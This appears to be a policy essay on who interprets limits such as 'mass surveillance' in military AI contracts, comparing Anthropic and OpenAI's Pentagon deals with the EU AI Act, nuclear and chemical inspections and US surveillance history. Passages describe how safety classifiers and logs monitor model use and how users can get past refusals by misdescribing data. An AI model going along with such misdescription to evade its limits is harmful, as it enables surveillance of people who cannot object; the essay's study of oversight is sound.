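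Much of the Coons–Reed text is now in the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, Congress's annual defence bill. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* reports that Slotkin took the inclusion of AI limits in the committee's opening draft as evidence of agreement between the parties. The committee approved the bill 18 to 9 in June. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill's surveillance protections are less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' proposals.

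The House passed its own version of the defense bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The House committee's draft left the details of autonomous weapons policy largely to the Pentagon and gave it a year to update that policy (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). Congress hadn't settled the matter by 22 October, when the Center for American Progress urged it to put robust limits in the final bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

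### The European Union's list

The European Union already has a law of this kind. Article 5 of its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bans eight practices and has applied since 2 February 2025. It doesn't ban "mass surveillance" as such. It names particular techniques, and the European Commission, which proposed the law, published guidelines explaining them two days after the bans took effect. Three of the bans are especially relevant to surveillance:

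| Banned practice | Unclear wording | What the guidelines add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Using AI to build face-recognition databases by scraping images from the internet or CCTV | "Untargeted" scraping | Scraping is untargeted if it takes in as much as possible without focusing on particular people. Searching for pictures of one named suspect is allowed. |
| Predicting whether a person will commit a crime | A prediction based "solely" on profiling or personality traits | Forecasting where crime will happen is generally outside the ban. |
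| Police use of face recognition and similar tools in public places | "Real-time" identification | Identification stops being real-time, at the latest, once the person has probably left the place. |

The guidelines help, but they also show officials where each ban ends. A police force could film a march and identify the faces after everyone has gone home, under the looser rules for later identification. Article 5 also has no ban aimed at location records, so the phone project would probably fall outside it unless the agency used the results for something the article does ban, such as predicting crimes. Other European laws, especially on data protection, might still apply.

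Even real-time identification has exceptions, for finding certain victims and missing people, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must first pass its own law allowing such uses, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency the police may start at once, but they must apply within 24 hours, and if the request is refused they must stop and delete the results. Somebody outside the police therefore interprets the exception close to the moment of use. Among the American proposals, only the Coons–Reed bill has anything similar, because a judge would have to issue the warrant. However, the Department would first decide whether its project needed one.

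National regulators enforce the bans and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They can use the Commission's guidelines, but these aren't binding, and the Commission acknowledges in them that only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A national court that is unsure what "untargeted" means can refer the question to the Court of Justice, and a court of last resort generally must. The ruling usually takes more than a year, but it then applies in every member state, so the word can't permanently mean different things for companies in Portugal and Poland.

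The Act would not have settled the Pentagon's dispute, however, because it exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The word "exclusively" will also need interpreting. If an army lends a system to the police for use against ordinary crime, the Act applies to the police's use, but officials could avoid the Act by describing a mixed project as national security. The EU regulates police forces and companies but exempts armies and intelligence agencies, whereas the American proposals restrict only the military.

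### Slow laws and people with no contract

Legislatures are slow. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nearly four years before the bans took effect. Section 702, the surveillance law that Wittes considered as a possible boundary for Claude's work, lapsed on 12 June 2026 after Congress repeatedly deadlocked over renewing it, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Even a law that passes can take years to have an effect. Basumallik and colleagues point out that last year's defence act gave the Pentagon until June 2027 to design a way to assess its AI models and until January 2028 to assess the major ones, although developers release new models many times a year.

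One proposal is to have detailed rules on autonomous weapons expire after a year or two, which would force Congress to revisit them. That would suit a weapons rule that might become too rigid, but it is risky for a surveillance ban. If Congress deadlocks again, the ban would lapse and "any lawful use" would again include whatever the ban had covered.

A statute gives people outside an agency grounds to object, although it doesn't stop the agency from applying its own secret interpretation, as US agencies have sometimes done with surveillance law. Inside the agency, an analyst may refuse an order to break a statute because the order is unlawful, whereas an order that only breaches a supplier's contract is probably lawful. Federal law also protects employees who report a violation of law to an inspector general or to Congress.

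Legislation can also give people under surveillance a way to challenge it. In 2020 Privacy International, a British charity that had no contract with anyone involved, persuaded the EU Court of Justice that EU privacy law applied when Britain made telecoms companies hand over communications data in bulk to its intelligence agencies. The AI Act's national security exclusion seems designed to prevent a similar result, since it applies "regardless of the type of entity" doing the work. But where the Act does apply, anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a regulator.

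Americans would find it harder to enforce the proposed bans in court. None of the four proposals creates a right to sue, so people would have to rely on general laws against unlawful government action. They would also have to show that the surveillance had affected them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to section 702 because the lawyers, journalists and activists suing couldn't show that the government had intercepted their communications or was about to. The two million phone owners would face the same obstacle unless somebody told them about the project.

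## Whether the interpreter can see how the system is used

An interpreter can't apply a restriction to a use it doesn't know about. Visibility is the interpreter's ability to learn what people did with the system. Suppose a contract makes the developer's reading of "mass surveillance" final, but the developer never finds out that an agency is analysing location records from two million phones. The agency's lawyers will then decide whether the ban covers the project, just as they would if the contract had given them that power. The phones' owners can't challenge the project either, because they have never heard of it.

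An interpreter can still do some good without knowing how a system is used. A panel could rule in the abstract that "surveillance" includes the analysis of purchased phone records, and an honest agency doing that analysis would then stop. Some disputes are also mainly about what a text allows, as the American argument over the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was in the 1980s. But an abstract ruling works only if the agency recognises that it covers its own project. An agency that classifies its analysis of phone records as "traffic research" could accept the ruling and carry on.

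### What Anthropic could see

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic couldn't read the Department's prompts to Claude Gov but did receive some feedback. Before each new model goes into use, the Department and outside cloud companies test it on prompts that imitate real work and compare the model's answers with people's. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, and only responds to the Department's comments and requests.

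This kind of feedback gives a developer a lopsided view. Anthropic was most likely to hear about uses that its training had already prevented. If Claude refused to profile a million people, somebody would probably complain, and Anthropic would learn what the analysts had wanted. But nobody would have a reason to mention it if Claude did the work well.

Anthropic can't open Claude Gov's risk scores, but an auditor might use high scores to decide which prompts to examine first. The scores couldn't show whose records an analyst was searching. The court didn't identify who reads the scores, if anyone does, or what makes a prompt risky.

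Anthropic's lack of access also helped it in court, where the government backed away from its claim that the company could tamper with Claude during an operation. A developer that could read prompts as officers typed them would be a better-informed interpreter, but the government could more easily portray it as a spy or a saboteur.

The Department can't see everything either. Its lawyers worried about hidden limits in the software, and Bloomberg Government reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that the company couldn't alter its tools without the military's permission. That doesn't fully answer the worry, because a developer could train a limit into a model before delivering it. Perhaps the Department could accept audits of its use in exchange for a fuller account of what the developer trained the model to refuse.

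### What OpenAI says it can see

OpenAI says its cloud setup and classifiers let it check for itself that nobody crosses its red lines. If the classifiers run on every prompt, OpenAI has a much better chance than Anthropic had of noticing an analyst who asks which phones visit a particular mosque every Friday.

In a leaked memo quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, Amodei called such safeguards "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military work. He argued that a model lacks information about whether a human will review its answer or whether the data it is analysing came from Americans. A user can often get past a refusal by misdescribing the data.

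Amodei was writing about a rival that had just won the deal he had lost, and his percentages were only a "general sense". His argument also counts against the refusals that Anthropic trains into Claude. But he was right that much of what an interpreter needs to know never appears in the conversation with the model:

| What the interpreter needs to know | Would the prompts and answers show it? | Where else an auditor could look |
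| --- | --- | --- |
| What the analyst asked for | Yes, if the system keeps them | The analyst's written instructions |
| Whether the phones belong to Americans | Only if the analyst or the data mentions it | The purchase contract and the database's labels |
| How many people the search covered | Not always, because the model may receive only the results | The database's own search log |
| What the agency did with the answer | Usually not | Case files and watch lists |
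| Whether an officer really considered a proposed strike | No | The weapon system's records, including how long the officer took |

Unlike a classifier, OpenAI's cleared employees could ask about these things. But secrecy rules generally let them share classified facts only with people who have both a clearance and a need to know. The executives and lawyers who would decide whether to end the contract over a breach might not be allowed to know what the breach was, so the company would need cleared people in its legal department as well as beside the analysts.

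Some of this was still a plan when OpenAI announced it. Connie LaRossa, who leads the company's policy work on US national security, said in early March that the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated". The Decoder reported a three-month period to work out the technical mechanisms and the situations in which the Department would use the models.

Outsiders can't easily check what the two sides agreed. The Intercept (2026) reported that an OpenAI official promised a fuller explanation of the contract, then told a critic that she had no obligation to share its wording. The Intercept later sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the suit produced more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Only one contract in the set, OpenAI's, reflects a deployment on classified networks.

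Even the status of the released text is in dispute. One document specifies a model with "minimal refusal rates", which would also cut off the complaints from which a developer learns how its model is used. OpenAI says that the document was a draft and that it rejected the phrase. Biddle reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) that a government lawyer first confirmed the document was the signed contract, then told the outlet hours later to disregard the confirmation. Outsiders who can't establish which text was signed are unlikely to find out how analysts used the system.

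### How nuclear inspectors report and governments judge

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has spent decades checking what secretive governments do with nuclear material. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make any and must declare their nuclear material to the agency. Inspectors check the declarations by measuring stocks, sealing containers, installing cameras and taking swabs. The agency's Director General reports what they find to a Board of Governors made up of 35 countries. The Board decides whether a country has broken its obligations and can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

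In Iran, inspectors found man-made uranium particles at several places that the government had never declared. Western officials suspect that the particles came from a secret weapons programme that lasted until 2003, while Iran maintains that its nuclear work is entirely peaceful. The IAEA's Board passed five resolutions between 2020 and 2024 calling on Iran to cooperate. The Board said in a resolution reproduced by Iran Watch that Iran had cleaned up sites and never given a technically credible explanation (IAEA, 2025).

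On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. According to UN Geneva (2025), inspectors had been unable to determine whether Iran's nuclear programme was "exclusively peaceful". The Board treated Iran's failure to cooperate as a breach in itself.

The Board also had to take a position on Iran's obligations. The summary of the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) lists Iran's refusal to apply modified Code 3.1 among the country's failures. That rule requires a country to tell the agency about a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. Iran had stopped applying it in 2021. The agency's position was that a country can't drop the rule unilaterally, and swab samples couldn't settle whether that was correct.

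Iran responded to the vote by announcing a new enrichment plant "in a secure location", according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025). The next day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States later joined. Iran hasn't let inspectors into the bombed sites since. It reached an agreement with the agency on how to resume inspections there, but cancelled it after the Board passed another resolution in November 2025, according to Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025).

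In June 2026 the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to direct Iran to account for its enriched uranium, according to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA Board of Governors passes resolution ordering Iran disclosure* (2026). On 9 September, nearly 15 months after the finding, the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) explains that new penalties are unlikely because Russia and China can veto them. The agency still can't verify the status of Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium, which it estimates at 972 pounds. Iran says inspections are "materially impossible" during its war with the United States and Israel.

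The inspectors uncovered facts that Iran hadn't declared, but they couldn't keep monitoring without Iran's cooperation. An AI contract could copy the Board's approach by treating a customer's failure to keep its logs or show them to an auditor as a breach. The developer then wouldn't have to prove that anyone had carried out mass surveillance. Iran's reply suggests that such a clause needs an exception for records the customer can't produce, and a way to check that it can't produce them.

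### Chemical inspections and the meaning of "law enforcement"

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors even stronger powers on paper. Member states declare relevant chemicals and plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and inspectors from its Technical Secretariat routinely visit declared sites. A member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the accused state can't refuse. But that state may protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment, logging off computers or limiting laboratory tests to checking whether particular chemicals are present.

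No member appears to have ever demanded a challenge inspection. A government that accuses a rival risks retaliation, and it looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. After the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a nerve agent, 45 members sent Russia questions instead. Neither side liked the other's answers, according to The Trench's *OPCW*, an account of the organisation's 2021 conference. A developer with a right to audit its largest customer might be just as reluctant to use that right. Routine audits are easier to carry out because they don't involve an accusation.

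The OPCW's Secretariat establishes facts, and the member states decide what to do about them. Its investigators blamed Syria in April 2021 for a chemical attack three years earlier, and the members voted that month to suspend Syria's voting rights. Substantive decisions need a two-thirds majority when the members can't reach consensus, as The Trench explains.

The members also interpret the convention itself. It bans the use of toxic chemicals as weapons but permits them for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes", as long as the types and quantities fit the purpose. Police may use tear gas to disperse a riot, for example. The word "including" suggests that law enforcement covers more than riot control, but the convention doesn't define what else it covers.

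Interpreters can know how something is used and still take years to decide whether a rule allows it. In October 2002 Russian special forces ended an armed siege at Moscow's Dubrovka Theatre by filling it with an aerosol of sedating chemicals. They freed hostages, but the chemicals killed 125 people, according to Arms Control Today's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*. The world knew about the gas within days, without any inspection, but the OPCW's members took 19 years to decide whether "law enforcement" covered this kind of use.

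The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board supplied the technical facts, reporting in 2018 that these sedatives act mainly on the central nervous system, whereas the effects of tear gas are usually limited to temporary irritation. The sedatives can be very dangerous as an aerosol because they spread unevenly, people respond to them differently, and police need them to work fast.

The member states then interpreted the restriction. The OPCW's Executive Council recommended a decision in March 2021, and the full conference adopted it on 1 December by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions. The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) declares such use "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". It also includes a request that the scientists keep reviewing the evidence, since the interpretation depends on what they currently know.

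Russia voted against the decision. Its envoy, Alexander Shulgin, complained that it contradicted the convention and didn't specify the banned chemicals, TASS reported. He said there were about 10,000 such substances, with uses in farming and medicine. That overstates the problem, because the decision covers only aerosols for law enforcement, not farming or medicine. A list of names would also be easy to evade with a new compound. But Shulgin had a point about clarity, since a police force has to work out whether the decision covers a particular chemical.

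### Dividing the work in an AI contract

The IAEA and the OPCW give fact-finding to technical staff and interpretation to somebody else, and an AI contract could do the same. A cleared auditor inside the agency's network might report that in March analysts used the model to link two million phones to home addresses, that the agency had bought the records, and that it had no warrants. A judge, a panel or even the developer could decide from those facts whether the project was mass surveillance, without reading a prompt or learning whom the agency was looking for.

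This would remove much of the security objection to letting the developer interpret the restriction, because the developer would have no live access to military systems. It would also let the parties choose a panel's members for their judgement, since only the auditor would need access to the most sensitive records.

The auditor could still influence the result by choosing which facts to report. If the contract requires the auditor to record only the "collection" of data, the report will omit the analysis, which in effect adopts the narrow reading of "surveillance" before any interpreter sees the case. The parties should agree at the start on a list of facts to report, including those that matter only on the broader reading. The interpreter should also be able to ask the auditor to investigate further questions.

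Separation doesn't fully protect the fact-finders from politics. Iran's ambassador called the September resolution a "political tool" and said it had destroyed confidence in the whole agency's impartiality, although governments had voted on it and inspectors had only supplied the facts. An agency that loses a dispute over a surveillance ban might attack the auditor in the same way. A fixed term and a published method would make the auditor harder to discredit or replace.

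### Where the comparison with arms control breaks down

Inspectors can find uranium particles at a site, sometimes even after a government has cleaned it, but they can't take a comparable sample from a server to learn what prompts it received last year. Electricity bills and chip counts can show that a model was running, but not what anyone asked it. Microsoft's investigators had a similar problem when they relied on the company's own records, which showed how much storage the Israeli ministry used but not what it stored.

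Better logs would help with this. Each entry can include a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so that deleting or changing an entry breaks the chain. The developer could hold the latest fingerprint without seeing a single prompt, and an auditor could later check the log against it. This method reveals tampering but not work that was never logged. For instance, an analyst could move the data to another company's model.

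The other difference is that countries consented to nuclear and chemical inspections by treaty, partly because their rivals did too. The Pentagon has made no such promise to its AI suppliers, and it can buy from another if one insists on audits. A developer has some leverage because the military depends on its supplier for new versions of the model, as the D.C. Circuit noted in its April order in Anthropic's case (excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The developer could ask for an audit report before delivering each new version. The Department might see that condition as another veto, so the parties would have to write it into the original contract.

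Visibility is a smaller problem with most private customers, because their prompts usually pass through servers that the developer or its cloud partner runs. These customers can agree to checks when they accept the terms. A bank may still want to keep its data secret, but it can't classify the developer's logs.

### Whether anyone can audit logs inside a classified system

Claude Gov's risk scores show that a monitoring program can run beside a model in national-security work, but not that anyone independent can read the results. Oversight of older surveillance systems is more encouraging. Justice Department lawyers review the FBI's searches of data gathered under section 702, and a court opinion released in 2023 disclosed more than 278,000 improper searches. So cleared auditors can check classified searches, and the public can learn how many were improper. However, those auditors belong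 to the same executive branch as the FBI, and a search for one name is easier to judge than a long conversation about an uploaded database.

Two kinds of evidence would do much to settle the question for language models. The contracts or their technical annexes could show whether the system saves whole prompts, answers and uploaded files or only a score, how long it keeps them, and who can delete them. The Intercept is still waiting for the classified-network contracts of OpenAI's competitors. A public report from an inspector general with a security clearance would be more convincing if the inspector had picked a sample of prompts and traced each one to a project and a source of data.

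The best evidence would come from a trial in which cleared testers ran 200 mock projects on the classified system, half of them forbidden, and mislabelled the data in some of the forbidden ones. An auditor who hadn't been told which projects were forbidden would try to identify them from the logs alone. If the auditor caught the accurately labelled forbidden projects but missed most of the mislabelled ones, Amodei's main objection would be right, and auditors would also need the agency's purchase records and case files.

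## Whether parties read their own limits in their own favour

Suppose an auditor reports that an agency linked two million phones to home addresses, and the contract lets the agency's own lawyers decide whether that was surveillance. How much to trust their answer depends partly on how governments have interpreted limits on themselves in the past. Two American cases are especially useful because officials eventually released much of the secret record.

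### Lasers and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defences against long-range missiles. Each could keep a limited number of interceptors at fixed land sites. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying anti-missile systems or components that were mobile or based at sea, in the air or in space.

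The difficulty was with weapons nobody had built yet. Article II defined an ABM system as one "to counter strategic ballistic missiles", "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. The negotiators also initialled side agreements, reproduced in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements Regarding the Treaty* (1972). One of these, Agreed Statement D, covered future systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers. If either side created one, the two governments would have to discuss and agree on specific limits.

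For 13 years American officials gave these texts a strict reading, later called "narrow" or "traditional". They took the word "currently" to mean that Article II's list gave only examples. A laser that shot down missiles therefore counted as an ABM system, and Article V banned testing it in space. On this reading, Statement D only stopped either side from deploying lasers at the permitted land sites without a further agreement.

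The permissive reading, called "broad", treated Article II's list as complete. Lasers weren't on the list, so under this reading Article V didn't apply to them and Statement D was the only limit. Because Statement D mentioned systems being "created", each side could develop and test lasers anywhere, including in orbit, as long as it didn't deploy them.

The Reagan administration adopted the permissive reading in October 1985, two and a half years after the President called for a nationwide missile defence. His call led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", which included research on lasers in space. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, spent two and a half weeks on the question and consulted only one of the treaty's negotiators, Paul Nitze, who by then worked for the administration. On 6 October Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, announced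 on a Sunday talk show that the treaty "approved and authorized" testing and development.

Reagan was open about why the new, broader reading was useful. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* quotes him as telling reporters that, as SDI progressed, the narrow reading "could interfere with and set us back". In an October 1987 statement published by the Reagan Library, he said the broader reading would save time and money. That reading could still have been correct, and its supporters had a serious argument. Soviet negotiators had resisted American proposals to control futuristic weapons, so the narrow reading might have bound the United States to a promise the Soviet Union had never made.

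Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, tested that argument against the secret negotiating record. The Senate had taken many months to obtain it, according to *Senate Has Stake in Reading of ABM Pact* (Frye, 1986). The record included a conversation from September 1971 in which an American negotiator asked whether the Soviet wording of Article V covered "any type of present or future components", and his Soviet counterpart agreed that it did.

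Nunn published his review over three days in March 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *ABM Review Wrong on All Counts, Nunn Says* reported that he acknowledged "some ambiguities" in the record but found credible evidence that the Soviets had accepted the ban. He also concluded that Sofaer had misjudged what the Nixon administration told the Senate in 1972 and how both countries had behaved since. Sofaer conceded that his study of the Senate debate had been "incomplete" but stood by his view of the negotiations.

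In a report that September, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee called the reinterpretation the "most flagrant abuse of the Constitution's treaty power in 200 years" (quoted in Koplow 1989, *Constitutional Bait and Switch*). Congress then used its control of the budget to block tests that went beyond the strict reading. In 1988 the Senate approved the next major arms treaty, on intermediate-range missiles, on the condition that presidents keep to the understanding they shared with the Senate at ratification unless Congress or the Senate approved a change.

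The Clinton administration formally returned to the strict reading of the ABM Treaty in July 1993, as Malamud (1993) reported in *U.S. to Adhere to "Narrow" ABM Interpretation*. The headline of the Roanoke Times' *Clinton Kills Star Wars, Strictly Interprets Treaty* (1993) suggests that the administration had little use for the permissive reading by then. The government's plans for space weapons had changed since 1985, while the treaty's wording had stayed the same.

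Settling what counted as an ABM system wouldn't have ended the argument. A State Department *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Nitze and John Rhinelander, the American negotiators' former legal adviser, agreed that the central issue was what counted as a "component". The Federation of American Scientists made a similar point about "component" and "development", and suggested measurable thresholds, such as the width of a laser's mirror.

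Officials in the Defense Secretary's office went further and, according to a State Department memorandum, argued that an ordinary interceptor missile used "other physical principles" if it found its target by infrared and ultraviolet light instead of radar. Similarly, an agency that has to accept that "surveillance" covers analysis might start arguing about what counts as "mass" surveillance.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

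The Soviet Union also read the same treaty in its own favour. In 1983 American intelligence discovered a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 740 kilometres from the nearest border. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, because an inland one might help direct a missile defence. The Soviet government replied that this radar was for tracking objects in space, a purpose that Agreed Statement F allowed.

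The day after McFarlane's broadcast, Nitze warned him in a secret *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State* that the new American reading could weaken the case against Krasnoyarsk. Statement F allowed space-tracking radars without qualification. Washington could call the radar a violation only by reading that sentence in the light of the whole treaty, yet it had to read Statement D more or less by itself to allow laser tests. Nitze doubted that the United States would gain from reading sentences in isolation. He added that the traditional interpretation was enough for the whole $26 billion, five-year SDI programme.

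The treaty had already given the two countries a place to discuss such disputes, the Standing Consultative Commission, where a commissioner from each side met in private at least twice a year. The commissioners could exchange information and agree on definitions, but neither could overrule the other, and no third member could break a tie.

The commission worked well when both governments wanted a solution. In the 1970s the Americans complained that a Soviet air-defence radar had been running during anti-missile tests. The Soviets stopped, and in 1978 the two sides agreed on what "tested in an ABM mode" meant. But the commission couldn't resolve the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar. For years the Soviets stood by their explanation while offering to give up the radar in return for American concessions, including a promise to follow the strict reading.

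In September 1989 the Soviet government agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions, and a month later the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it violated the treaty. The Soviets had probably built it inland to save money, since complying with the treaty would have required one or two radars in remote north-eastern Siberia.

A joint committee of developer and customer would probably have the same strengths and weaknesses as the commission. It could clear up honest misunderstandings, such as the one that may have followed Anthropic's question about the Maduro raid, but it would deadlock if the customer was determined to continue.

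### How "relevant" came to cover nearly every phone call

The second case, which began in secret, concerns Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act. Congress passed the Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Section 215 let the FBI ask a court to order businesses to hand over records. From 2006, the FBI had to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant" to an authorised investigation. Prosecutors must meet a similar standard when they subpoena a suspect's bank statements.

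The government used Section 215 to obtain records of nearly every phone call to, from or within the United States. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Government lawyers argued that the National Security Agency (NSA) finds unknown terrorists by following chains of calls from a suspect's number, and that analysts need all the records because nobody can tell in advance which calls will belong to a chain. By this reasoning, every record was relevant because a few might turn out to be useful.

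The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court first approved the programme in May 2006 after hearing only from the government. More than a dozen of its judges later renewed it. The court's first opinion explaining why Section 215 allowed the programme came in August 2013, after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked one of the orders. In their brief supporting Anthropic, the ACLU and CDT cite Representative James Sensenbrenner, one of the law's main drafters. He had modelled the law on ordinary subpoenas and thought the secret reading bore no relation to what a subpoena could have obtained.

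The ACLU sued, and it could show that the surveillance affected it because it was a customer of the Verizon company that the leaked order required to hand over call records. A trial judge upheld the programme in December 2013, which suggests that the government's reading wasn't absurd. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), the federal appeals court in New York unanimously disagreed and called the reading "unprecedented and unwarranted". Congress had required records to be relevant to a particular investigation, but the government was storing them for possible use in future ones.

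The government also argued that Congress had accepted its reading by renewing the law in 2010 and 2011. The judges rejected that argument too, partly because the public had known nothing about the programme. The next month, Congress passed a law ending the bulk collection. The secret reading had lasted nine years, whereas McFarlane met strong protest within days of announcing his on television.

The NSA also read the secret court's orders in its own favour. The orders allowed analysts to search the phone records only for numbers they reasonably suspected were linked to terrorism. But the agency also compared incoming records with an "alert list", which in January 2009 held 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had passed that test. The NSA said it had thought the rule applied only to "archived" records, and the incoming ones hadn't been archived yet. Judge Reggie Walton pointed out that the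 NSA itself decided when to archive a record, so its reading made the rule "merely optional". An AI contract that restricted searches of a "stored" database could be open to the same reading.

### "Collect" and "publicly available"

Under Defense Department rules from 1982, information counted as "collected" only when an employee received it for official use, a definition few outsiders would have guessed. If the data was gathered electronically, someone also had to process it into intelligible form. An agency could therefore store millions of messages without having "collected" them.

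Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous writers, links this kind of usage to a Senate hearing in March 2013. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said "no" when a senator asked whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. He later compared collecting data to taking a book off a library shelf and reading it. He then apologised to the Senate committee for an erroneous answer and said he hadn't been thinking of the phone records. The special definition may therefore have been only an excuse, but an official could offer it in public.

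The Department has since moved closer to ordinary English. Under its 2016 general manual, information counts as collected when an agency receives it, although separate rules cover the NSA's interception work.

Another definition in the same manual is more convenient for the Department. The ACLU and CDT point out that the Department counts information as "publicly available" if anyone can buy or subscribe to it. A database of people's movements can therefore count as public even if no ordinary person has ever seen it. They add that several of the Department's agencies have bought access to internet records that can reveal which websites Americans visit.

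An agency lawyer who says the law permits buying such data may be reading it correctly. The main statute on stored communications dates from 1986 and restricts what phone and internet companies may give the government, but it doesn't apply to data brokers, a gap that Amodei complained about.

The Constitution is more open to argument. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police needed a warrant to get seven days of a suspect's phone-location records from his phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency regards *Carpenter* as a "narrow" decision that doesn't address purchases. The ACLU and CDT also describe a theory set out by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Under this theory, the company selling the data can consent on behalf of the person the data describes, at least if that person isn't "present" and objecting, which someone unaware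 of the sale can't do.

EFF expects similar readings of AI contracts. It notes that the Pentagon reportedly agreed to follow Anthropic's red lines only "as appropriate".

### Developers who changed their own rules

AI companies have also loosened their limits when governments wanted to buy, though mostly by rewriting them in public:

| Company | Original limit | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Its usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses | In January 2024 it removed those words but kept a ban on developing weapons. It was already working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity tools. |
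| Anthropic | Its general usage policy didn't allow some intelligence work | In June 2024 it announced exceptions for selected government agencies, such as for analysing foreign intelligence. |
| Meta | The terms for its Llama models banned military use and espionage | In November 2024 it exempted US national-security agencies and their contractors. |
| Google | Its AI principles ruled out weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms | In February 2025 it dropped both promises. Its reported agreement with the Pentagon came later. |

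A seller is entitled to change its offer, and these changes were public enough for critics to object, so they are weaker evidence of bad faith than a secret definition of "relevant". But all four companies moved in the direction a valuable customer would have wanted. Also, if a company can rewrite a limit for its next contract, that limit is a poor guide to what the company will forbid in five years.

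There is less evidence of how developers interpret the words they keep. According to press reports cited by the ACLU and CDT, Anthropic didn't object to the use of its models on information gathered under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which may include Americans' messages from the section 702 programme. Anthropic could argue that Congress authorised the programme and a court supervises it, but a sceptic could reply that the company chose a meaning of "mass surveillance" that spared one of its customer's most important programmes. Although the two groups supported Anthropic, they wrote that this raised "important questions" about where the company had drawn its line.

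Developers sometimes read their rules against a valuable customer too. Semafor reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had refused requests from contractors working for federal law-enforcement agencies because it wouldn't allow some kinds of domestic surveillance. Officials complained that its rules were vaguely worded and that it was interpreting them broadly. Anthropic also refused to drop its last two restrictions for the Pentagon.

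OpenAI tightened its Pentagon terms after the public backlash. EFF cites early reports that ChatGPT's uninstall rate had risen by nearly 300%. Employees, users and the press can therefore push a developer towards a stricter reading, but only if they know about the contract. An intelligence agency working in secret faces much less of that pressure.

### Officials who held their own side to the rule

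Government lawyers sometimes refuse to read legal limits in the government's favour. In March 2004 Justice Department lawyers concluded that part of President Bush's secret surveillance programme, the bulk gathering of records about Americans' emails, was unlawful. The White House renewed the programme without their approval, and senior officials, including the acting attorney general and the FBI director, prepared to resign. Bush then suspended the bulk gathering, but four months later the secret surveillance court approved it on a different legal theory.

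Inspectors have also had some success. In 2016 the NSA's own reviewers found that analysts had been breaking a rule against searching certain intercepted data for Americans. The agency told the court, and in April 2017 it stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a foreign target, which had caused most of the problems. Justice Department lawyers had reported the alert list in 2009. In both cases the officials answered to a court that could refuse to renew the programme.

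The ABM dispute seems to have made later lawyers more careful. In 1996 the Clinton administration wanted to redraw a map attached to a treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Its lawyers decided that the change would not formally amend the treaty but would alter an understanding shared with the Senate, so the administration needed approval under a condition the Senate had adopted in 1988.

Governments can also claim a permissive reading and then hold back. Reagan's officials called the broad reading "fully justified" but kept SDI tests within the strict one, even before Congress required it. Koplow describes an earlier example. The Nixon and Ford administrations maintained that the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of poison gas in war, didn't cover tear gas or herbicides, although most of the international community disagreed. In 1974 Ford's officials nevertheless offered to renounce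 the first use of both in war, with some exceptions.

The Defense Intelligence Agency may have shown similar restraint with its location data. It kept Americans' records in a separate database that staff needed permission to search, and told Congress in 2021 that it had granted permission only five times in two and a half years. The agency was reporting on itself, though, and the people in the database had no way to check its account.

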